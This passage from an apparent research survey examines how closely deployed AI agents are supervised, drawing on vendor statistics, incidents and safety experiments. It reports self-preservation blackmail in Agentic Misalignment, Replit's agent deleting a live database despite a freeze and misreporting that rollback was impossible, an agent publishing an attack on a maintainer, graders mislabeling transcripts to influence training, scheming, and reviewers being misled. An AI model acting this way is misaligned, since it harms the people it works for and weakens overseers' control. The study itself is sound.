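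Anthropic has since changed auto mode. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, auto mode missed 12% of them before the changes and 7% after. The trial's headline figures don't count harmless actions that were wrongly blocked, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. In the earlier tests on ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4%.

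Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model rate how much harm each involved and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and some may have chosen manual approval because the job was risky. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so such harm is much rarer in ordinary use if the safety system works at all well.

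### Figures from OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI introduced a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works inside the company. When Codex asks to do something outside its sandbox, such as contacting a website, a second model decides whether to allow the action.

In an example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The user therefore had to answer three prompts, instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required.

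OpenAI's reviewer was built to check every request and approves about 99% of them, so the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users is compatible with careful review.

Trębacz and colleagues note that the proportions vary with the task and the sandbox, and that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They add that the reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it offers little protection against a model that hides its intentions. In synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped, close to auto mode's 89% in the trial, although the commands tested were different.

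A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command that begins with `python`. Two companies have found the same habit among users of different products, so it is unlikely to result from Claude Code's design.

Cursor has made model review the default for new users of its agent. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Codex's lower rate of 1% doesn't show that Cursor is stricter, because each product settles most actions before they reach the reviewer, and the remaining actions may be riskier in one product than in the other.

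*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI and academic economists, reports how many tasks people delegate at once. In the week before 11 June 2026, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had more than one Codex task running at a time, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's staff. Among the staff, 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point that week.

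The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June. For the top 1% of employees, the total was about 71 hours a day or more, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. Nobody can watch three agents day and night, so much of that work must be unsupervised, even if someone reviews the results. OpenAI's staff face no limits on use and know the product unusually well. Johnston and colleagues present them as a possible preview of other workplaces, not as typical users.

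Requests are also getting bigger. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A model estimated these times from the text of the requests, for a small sample of users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. Some of the rise may reflect people using Codex more, because each extra request is another chance to pass the threshold.

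As The Next Web noted, every statistic in the study comes from a company that profits from the product. So do the figures from Anthropic and Cursor. The comparison between people and auto mode deserves particular caution because it supports a change that Anthropic had decided to make. Outsiders can't check any of these numbers against the underlying records.

### Agents that businesses build for themselves

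Surveys suggest that agents do much less unsupervised work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They received 306 valid responses and based their main results on the 86 that described a system in production or in a pilot with real users. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common fields.

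In one survey, 68% of deployed systems ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered this optional question, so the 68% represents about 41 systems.

One of the interviewed teams has an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then assesses whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each stage but can't change the order or do something else. Sixteen of the 20 teams use fixed workflows like this. Only one lets its agent explore freely, and that agent works in a sandbox with automated checks on its output.

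Teams also limit what the agent can reach. Six give their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in live systems and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Three teams use sandboxes or simulated environments. Another team gives its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but reports that the agent can get around these limits when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

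Claude Code averages around 10 actions per prompt, but some prompts set off more than 100. For two-thirds of the systems in the survey, 10 steps is the upper limit rather than the average, so the two figures are less similar than they look. Builders may also count a step differently from a tool call.

Pan and colleagues found that 74% of deployed systems rely on human evaluation, and Claude classified 73% of tool calls as having a human involved, but this similarity is also a coincidence. The 31 people who answered Pan and colleagues' question were describing how their teams check whether an agent's output is correct. A team could report human evaluation even if experts reviewed only a sample of the work a week later.

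The survey is also a rare source on the prompts of private systems. Thirty-three respondents gave the length of theirs.

| Length of system prompt | Share of deployed systems |
| --- | --- |
| Under 500 tokens | 51.5% |
| 500 to 2,500 tokens | 24.2% |
| 2,500 to 10,000 tokens | 12.1% |
| Over 10,000 tokens | 12.1% |

Five hundred tokens is fewer than 400 words of English, while the leaked prompts of coding agents average nearly 3,900 words. Each of the last two rows represents only four systems, but leaked prompts are probably still a poor guide to what a typical business writes. According to the interviews, long prompts mostly belong to agents that deal with outside customers, and they grow as teams add rules and exceptions. A contrived evaluation therefore isn't unrealistic just because its prompt is a few sentences long, though a short prompt in a real business usually comes with a narrow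 workflow.

Pan and colleagues recruited respondents at events about agents, through an online course and through professional networks. People whose projects failed were less likely to answer, and some companies don't allow their staff to take part, so the results mostly describe systems that reached users and were built by people willing to talk about them.

### What vendors document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a project by researchers at several universities, records 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. The information comes from what vendors publish. The researchers read documentation and sometimes opened accounts to look at the products, but did not test how the agents behaved.

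They rate autonomy on the five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role. The user directs the work at level 1, is a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4, and only an observer at level 5.

| Type of agent | Number | Usual level of autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat assistant with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
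| Browser agent | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business workflow agent | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, often 3 to 5 once running |

An employee sets up a business agent step by step, and afterwards an event such as a new email can start it with no one present. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. This can be consistent with the survey, where most systems stop within 10 steps, because an unsupervised workflow can be short. An agent that reads an email, looks up an account and drafts a reply takes only a few steps.

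Approval requirements vary by product type. Terminal agents ask for approval before sensitive actions such as editing files, while several browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments. Of the 30 agents, 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them, and four run autonomously without one. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for nine agents and no documented guardrails for another nine.

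Missing documentation doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, especially since only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections. Documentation also doesn't show whether people use a safeguard. The Index correctly recorded that coding agents in the terminal ask for confirmation, but a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's later data began with those checks off. The ratings don't measure the autonomy of agents in general, because the researchers included only products that had reached at least level 2.

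### Why the figures differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from counting different things.

| Source | What it counts | When | Whose agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February study | Tool calls, turns and sessions | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Anthropic's customers |
| Anthropic, August data | Prompts, sessions and users | Mid-2026 | Claude Code users |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Actions | Spring 2026 | OpenAI's staff |
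| Johnston and colleagues | Users and running time | Up to June 2026 | Codex users |
| Pan and colleagues | Deployed systems | April to November 2025 | Businesses in 26 fields |
| Staufer and colleagues | Products | End of 2025 | 30 prominent vendors' products |

Suppose an insurer has 20 programmers who use a coding agent that makes 10,000 tool calls a day. The insurer has also built an agent that handles 50 claims a day, making six tool calls per claim, and a nurse checks each result. In a sample of tool calls, the coding agent would account for 97% of the insurer's calls. In a survey of people who build agents, the claims agent would count as one system and the coding agent would not appear, because the insurer bought it. The Index would cover the coding agent, if it were prominent enough, but not the claims agent, because the public can't use it. The insurer's use of agents could therefore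 look mostly unsupervised or mostly supervised, depending on the method.

The industry also affects how much agents do unsupervised. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample and also dominates the MCP census. Programmers can test code and undo most changes, so they can let an agent run and then inspect the result. An insurer has good reason to check each case first, because it may learn of a mistake only when a patient's treatment is delayed or a loss appears in the accounts.

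The gap is probably also partly due to timing. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and they limited the number of steps partly because the agents' planning was unpredictable. Later models are more reliable, and the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Some of those teams may have loosened their limits since then.

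The people who supply this information know different things. A builder knows what the workflow permits but may not know how closely colleagues read the output. A model provider can count approvals but can't see a review done in another company's software. Asking users wouldn't reliably show how closely they supervise agents either, since most of the testers who approved a dangerous command presumably believed they were reviewing what the agent did.

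## Incidents in which the instructions or permissions are known

After an agent does visible damage, the people involved sometimes disclose settings they would otherwise keep private. A company may quote its prompt to explain why a chatbot gave offensive replies, or describe its access controls to defend a product. These accounts are often incomplete and self-interested, but they connect particular instructions and permissions to a real outcome, which collections of prompts and usage records rarely do.

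### Two prompt changes at xAI

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to users publicly on the social network X without a person approving each reply. In May 2025 it repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change made to the prompt on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to a company statement that IT-Online reproduced.

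Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to introduce stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and to publish its prompts on GitHub. The company had given a similar explanation in February, after Grok briefly censored some sources.

xAI did not release the wording of the change. When asked, Grok produced an instruction to accept the genocide claim as real and to raise it even in reply to unrelated questions. This fits what it had been posting, but Grok may have made it up. The general cause is therefore fairly clear, but the exact wording isn't. The Decoder (2025) also noted that xAI hadn't clarified whether the same change explained a reply in which Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll.

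xAI disclosed more about its next failure. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI updated Grok's public prompt, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Late on 7 July, an update to related code also brought a set of old instructions back into use, by accident according to xAI. Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily switched the bot off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

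xAI then ran ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time to find out what it contributes. It blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduced. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

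Only the first of these instructions looks risky on its own. An operator might well write the other two for a customer service bot. But when Grok replies to a hateful post, an instruction to reflect the post's tone calls for a hateful reply. A reviewer who didn't think about where Grok would use the prompt could easily have missed this.

The new public line about political incorrectness isn't among the three that xAI blamed. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too. xAI's tests don't rule this out. Removing a line can show that it mattered for this model, but a differently trained model might have stayed polite with all three lines in place.

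A week later xAI fixed two more faults, in a new model called Grok 4. Both came from a search tool combined with a gap in the prompt, rather than from a bad instruction. According to Willison (2025), Grok had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked what it thought, it searched for the views of xAI or Elon Musk, the company's founder.

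### A code freeze that no software enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Replit's customers build and run software largely by describing what they want. Lemkin's project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. SFist (2025) quotes another of the agent's directives, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent still deleted the live database, which according to Fortune (2025) held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

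Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and wrote that this "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund. Replit also began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. These fixes imply that the agent's instructions had been the only safeguard against its changing the live database.

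Afterwards, the agent described a "catastrophic failure" in its messages and claimed it had panicked when its queries came back empty. Newspapers repeated this explanation widely, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but LatestLY reproduces a post in which he reported that the rollback had worked. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, described rollback as covering database changes. If the agent was wrong about a documented feature of its own platform, its account of its motives is no more reliable. Lemkin told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's claim.

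It is still unclear why the agent went ahead despite the freeze. Replit's system prompt might have included an instruction to keep working, or the scaffold might have dropped the freeze from a long conversation, as can happen with limits that a user types in. The agent referred to the directives after the deletion, which suggests that they were still in its context, but Lemkin's questions could have reintroduced them. Ignoring a ban is a different fault from no longer having it in context. A firm separation between the databases would have prevented the loss in either case.

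### One engineer's permissions at Amazon

In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had been central to an outage in December 2025. Amazon rejected that account in replies to the newspaper and in a public rebuttal.

| Point | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool or with manual work |
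| Approval | Nobody intervened, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval | Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Effect | A 13-hour interruption to one system | One service in one region, with no customer inquiries |
| Another incident | An earlier disruption involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant | Also user error, with no effect on a "customer facing AWS service" |

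The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than their tone suggests. The role explains why the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon's public rebuttal doesn't mention the deletion. Its claim that the same thing could happen with any tool is true in the sense that anyone with that role could have deleted the environment, but Amazon's evidence doesn't show whether an engineer would have done so to fix a fault in a live service.

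According to employees, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. This arrangement is common and convenient, but it gives the agent access that the company granted assuming a person would exercise judgement. After the outage, Amazon required a second person's review for access to production systems.

Kiro's instructions remain unknown because neither side has published the task, the system prompt or the approval setting. If Kiro was using its default settings, the engineer could plausibly have approved the deletion, since people readily accept permission prompts. Alternatively, the engineer may have turned the prompts off.

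The dispute continued in March, when Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents" until someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon responded that only one of those incidents had involved AI, and that AI was not the cause. Outsiders cannot tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an awkward finding.

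### The agent that attacked a volunteer

The most complete set of instructions comes from a hobby project. Willison (2026) recounts that in February 2026 an agent submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, closed the submission. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

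The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an agent work continuously with little supervision. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and released its SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. Shambaugh published the file and the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog.

The file calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions and support free speech. One passage reads "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The file also includes some restraint, with a preference for "charm over cruelty" and a rule against leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game". It contains no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh found the file remarkable for "how unremarkable it is", since getting a model to misbehave usually takes an elaborate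 trick.

The operator's other instructions probably mattered as much. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work and blog often. When the agent reported comments on its submissions, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Someone who read only SOUL.md would not know about this instruction.

The agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not people outside the sandbox. The agent could still use GitHub and publish to a website without approval, which was all it needed to harm Shambaugh.

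The operator said they neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional", and kept it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent.

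His main evidence that the agent acted alone is that the code submission, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, with long posts appearing faster than a person could research and write them. But the operator is anonymous, could have sent messages throughout that period and might have invented the file. The agent published its own copy, which matches the operator's except that the last several lines are missing. The match is some evidence that the file is real, but the operator controlled both copies.

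Even if the file is genuine, the operator may not have written all of it. OpenClaw's default version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed, so the agent may have made its own instructions more combative. The operator also switched among models from several companies, so it is hard to attribute the behaviour to any one of them.

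### Instructions and access in the hands of attackers

Harmful instructions sometimes come from neither the operator nor the user. In 2025 a hacker added malicious code to Amazon Q Developer that instructed it to delete data from customers' computers, according to McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*. In such a case, even a sensible operator prompt could offer little protection.

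The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 is harder to classify. Most of the attack, as described in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), used familiar methods. In June an employee who worked on Binance's wallets, the software that stores and transfers its currency, downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. In September another engineer, who was job hunting, downloaded malicious code after a fake interview.

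On 20 October the attacker used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later the attacker used one of those machines to start the theft, and took 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

Binance has disclosed less about the AI tool. Its report does not establish whether a model followed the attacker's instructions or the attacker just used the tool's access. Accounts of the permissions also differ. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that co-chief executive He Yi described looser permissions for employees. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that she linked the theft to overly broad access that Binance granted while introducing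 AI tools, but adds that investigators have not determined the final technical cause.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert interviewed for the article treats the tool as part of the attack, and the sequence of events supports that. The sequence is much weaker evidence that a model behaved badly, because a model that did exactly what an apparently legitimate employee requested could have produced the same result.

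### Causes and resemblance to tests

The table gives the best-supported cause of each incident and the feature of a contrived evaluation that it most resembles.

| Incident | Best-supported cause | Similar feature in a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unusual instruction | A prompt that demands a particular political answer |
| Grok, July 2025 | Provocative and ordinary instructions combined, with no check before posting | A few changed lines in a prompt |
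| Replit | Missing enforcement | A ban that the agent is able to break |
| Kiro | Broad access, with instructions unknown | A destructive shortcut |
| matplotlib | Mildly unusual instructions and no approval step | A person who blocks the agent's goal |
| Amazon Q Developer | Outside attacker | Malicious instructions slipped into the agent's input |
| Binance | Outside attacker, probably helped by broad access | Unclear, because the tool's actions are not public |

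The categories overlap because each incident required both something that led to the action and access that allowed it. Replit's agent also had broad access, and someone could reasonably attribute the Kiro outage to missing enforcement. In practice, the categories differ in what would have prevented the harm. Better wording might well have prevented both Grok failures, while Replit and Amazon responded to their incidents by limiting what the agent or engineer could do.

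The matplotlib case looks most like a contrived evaluation. An agent with a strong identity and a goal was blocked by a named person, Shambaugh, and had the means to research him and attack him publicly. A critic might well call this far-fetched if it were a test scenario, but nobody planned the obstacle. Shambaugh closed the agent's submission for his own reasons.

The case is still not typical of deployment. The operator called it a "social experiment", and few businesses would tell an agent that it is a god and ask it not to report back. The Replit incident is more ordinary, since many developers write bans that no software enforces. It suggests that a test can realistically include such a ban, but it is not evidence for the realism of the secret plans or threatening messages that laboratory tests of harmful behaviour may add.

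A test can also cause a real incident. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### How publicity selects incidents

One well-documented incident can disprove the claim that nobody would set up an agent in a certain way, or that a certain safeguard is always enough, but it can't show how often the set-up fails. That requires knowing how many agents have similar settings and how many of them fail, including unreported failures. An unknown number of OpenClaw agents have had code rejected and moved on to another task without anyone writing about it.

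The failures that become public are also an unusual group. Grok's replies appeared on a social network where millions of people could see them, and a $6.3 billion theft is too large to hide. Lemkin was already documenting his experiment online when the database was deleted. MJ Rathbun happened to attack someone who had a blog and the skill to investigate.

An incident like the Kiro outage can easily stay private. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it, and the public learned of Kiro's role only because employees talked to a newspaper. GeekWire observed that numerous outlets then picked up the story. A small software company with the same problem would probably have restored its system without telling anyone.

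These differences can distort comparisons between kinds of failure. Suppose that in one year agents wrongly delete important data 1,000 times and attack named people 20 times. If 1% of the deletions and half of the attacks become public, the public record will show ten of each, although deletions were 50 times as common. Counting articles instead of incidents can add to the distortion. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists five reports for the Replit case, which was one deletion.

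These incidents are also a biased sample because they include only cases in which someone disclosed the settings. Companies have reason to disclose a prompt or permission error, because they can fix it quickly and it casts less doubt on the model. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorized edit and then some old instructions, and Amazon blamed a misconfigured role. These explanations may be correct, but a company that finds no such error has less to announce. Settings are therefore probably the main cause in a larger share of these incidents than of incidents overall.

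Attempts that safeguards stop are even harder to study. Binance reported that it had detected and prevented 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea in 2026, but outsiders have only the total. Outsiders also lack details of most cases in which a permission rule or a person blocks a deletion, so public reports cover failed safeguards far more than successful ones.

Changes in the number of reports over time are also hard to interpret. Between the Replit incident and the Binance theft, agents became much more common and journalists became more interested in them, so reports could have increased even if each agent had become safer.

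Internal records would be a better basis for calculating a rate because they can include incidents that never became public. Amazon, for example, says that it reviews operational incidents whether or not customers notice them. A company with such records could estimate how often each permission setting leads to damage if it also counted the tasks that agents carried out under each setting.

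## Experiments that vary instructions, goals and access

Experimenters can run an agent through the same scenario again with one line of its prompt removed, which nobody can do after a real incident. The results help show which settings are worth looking for in real deployments.

### A threat of replacement

The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025. In its main scenario, a model handles email for a fictional company and is assigned the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It reads that the company's new direction conflicts with this goal and that an executive will soon have the model wiped and replaced. Other emails reveal that the executive is having an affair. The model can send email without approval, and nobody tells it to blackmail anyone.

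Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. When the scenario included both a conflict over goals and a threat to replace the model, leading models blackmailed an executive in 65% to 96% of runs, according to VentureBeat.

The researchers also tested the conflict and the threat separately, and each alone led some models to blackmail. When both were removed, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. The models therefore needed something to gain from blackmail as well as the means to carry it out.

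Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, never blackmailing anyone, while Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), reports that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successor Opus 4.5, so its good score was weak evidence of its general behaviour. The scores of later models are better evidence, because Anthropic did not train them on close copies of the test. Their training data may still have included descriptions of the scenario, which has been public since 2025.

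Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause of the original behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chat without tools. The researchers later added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of the training conversations. The tools were not useful in those conversations, but the models improved faster on the misbehaviour tests. This suggests that good behaviour learned in chat did not fully carry over to settings with tools.

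In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is an ordinary change to a prompt, since operators often name their assistants. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats such a scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way fiction about AI usually goes. As support, they found that training on documents about Claude's intended values, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

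### Instructions to take initiative

A month before *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic described a different problem in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on the model and its tests. Anthropic called the problem "high-agency behavior". According to the main passage, which Willison quotes, the model frequently took drastic steps in scenarios where users were doing something seriously wrong, the model had access to a command line, and the system prompt included an instruction like "take initiative". These steps included locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and the police.

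In one test, the model worked for a fictional drug company and found evidence of manipulated clinical trial data. The Decoder reports that the model sent detailed documentation to the US Food and Drug Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission and a newsroom, though nobody had told it to contact them.

Anthropic stated that such behaviour had appeared only in tests with very broad tool access and special instructions to take initiative. The system card passage describes the wrongdoing, the access and the instruction together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It gives no rate beyond "frequently".

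An instruction to "take initiative" is much easier to imagine in a real prompt than an executive's affair. A manager might well give it to an agent that works overnight, without thinking about what the agent would do if it found evidence of fraud. Anthropic advised users to be careful with such instructions in contexts that could seem ethically questionable. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had given it similar encouragement.

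### Explicit long-term goals

*Agentic Misalignment* used a handful of scenarios. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested goals and pressure separately in 400 scenarios. They define scheming as covertly pursuing a misaligned goal. Language models wrote the scenarios, which each give an agent a role, some files, a set of tools and a short, harmless task. Another model simulated the tools by generating their outputs.

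The researchers then tested the agent with a long-term goal, with added pressure, with both and with neither. The pressure might be a warning that the agent would lose its contract if it failed. A second model judged whether each run involved scheming.

| What the prompt added | Runs judged to involve scheming, across models |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 22% to 32% |
| Pressure | 2 to 8 percentage points more than with nothing added |
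| A long-term goal | 74% to 81% |
| A long-term goal and pressure | Little more than with the goal alone |

The rates come from older models, including OpenAI's o1 (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), so they are weak evidence of how current products behave. The comparison between goals and pressure is more useful because it uses the same scenarios for each model, with and without the added text.

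Even that comparison probably makes goals look more powerful than they would in a fresh set of scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it when given a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it, and some of those four models were also in the main test.

The definition of scheming also makes this result more likely. A run counts as scheming only if it shows a sign that the agent is pursuing an objective beyond the short task and a sign that it is acting covertly. A prompt that assigns such an objective makes the first sign very likely. Some of the increase may therefore come from agents following their prompts in ways that the judge considered covert.

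Ruan and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels and report an accuracy of 83.03%, a precision of 83.03% and a recall of 100%. With perfect recall, accuracy and precision can both be 83.03% only if the judge flagged every run in the sample. The check therefore shows that about one flag in six was wrong, but not that the judge can identify runs that should not be flagged. Some of the 22% to 32% flagged with nothing added may be false alarms.

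These problems are unlikely to explain the whole effect of a goal, because the effect is so large. But the goals are unusual. In one example, a bank's security auditor is told to make itself hard to remove and so "ensure your continued deployment". Codex's /goal prompts also keep an agent working on a lasting objective, but the user chooses the objective, which is normally a piece of work.

Pressure had little effect here, while in Anthropic's scenario a threat of replacement was enough to produce blackmail. The most likely reason is that the agent in Anthropic's scenario had an obvious way to stop the threat. A prompt that mentions losing a contract gives the agent a reason to avoid failure, but the simplest way to do that is to do the task well.

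### A sentence about consequences

A model can also misbehave without an assigned goal or a threat, if its instructions conflict with values it already has. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* with models that graded other models' work. Each grader read a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The grader had to label whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

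The researchers varied one sentence in the grader's prompt. In the standard version, they told the grader that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to discourage similar behaviour in future models, so an honest label would help to train away the refusals. In the reversed version, they said this about "compliant" transcripts, and in a third version they left the sentence out.

Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls with the standard sentence. The rate was 27.8% without the sentence and 16.7% with the reversed one. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4% with the standard sentence to 3.3% with the reversed one. The transcripts and the correct answers were the same each time, so the stated consequence must have caused the change. Some graders also wrote in their reasoning that they were choosing the label because of its effect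 on training.

Part of the problem was that the question was vague. Some graders reasoned that a model that refuses a harmful request is complying with what its developer really wants. When the researchers defined "non-compliant" strictly, the rate for Mythos Preview with the standard sentence fell to 6.7%. In most of the remaining calls, Mythos Preview gave no valid label, usually because it declined to choose one.

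The size of the effect depends heavily on the subject. The researchers chose transcripts about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important, and graders from other companies were wrong in only about 1% to 14% of calls. Each percentage comes from 90 calls on 18 transcripts, so a different selection could change it considerably.

This set-up is close to ordinary work. AI companies use models to label training data, and a prompt explaining what the labels are for would be normal. Searching real prompts only for grand goals and threats would miss a prompt like this.

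### Leaving the scope unstated

Much of the risk in everyday coding comes from agents that do more than the user wanted. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling agents what they may do helps prevent this. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and a file called .env.old, which holds the only copy of some production passwords. Deleting the rubbish is fine, but deleting .env.old is overeager.

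The researchers wrote 76 such scenarios in two versions, with and without a block of text headed "Scope of consent" that set out what the user had authorized. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager with the scope text | Overeager without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

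For GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, the number rose from 0 to 13 of the 76 scenarios. Qu and colleagues conclude that a test which spells out the permitted scope measures how well an agent follows stated limits, not how well it works them out for itself.

The effect nearly disappeared in their main benchmark of 500 scenarios, which varied the scope information along with four other features. There, GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of scenarios with no scope information and 11.8% of those with an explicit limit. The difference for MiniMax-M2.7 was 3.1 points, and both differences could easily be due to chance. Varying other features at random shouldn't hide a large average effect, so the 76 hand-picked scenarios were probably unusually sensitive to the scope text, as the researchers suggest. The 17.1% figure is good evidence that such text can matter, but it is a poor estimate of its usual effect.

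A later experiment found a much stronger effect in tasks designed to be ambiguous. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 maintenance tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (Alibaba's coding agent). The tasks involved cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or branches of code. In one, a user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit.

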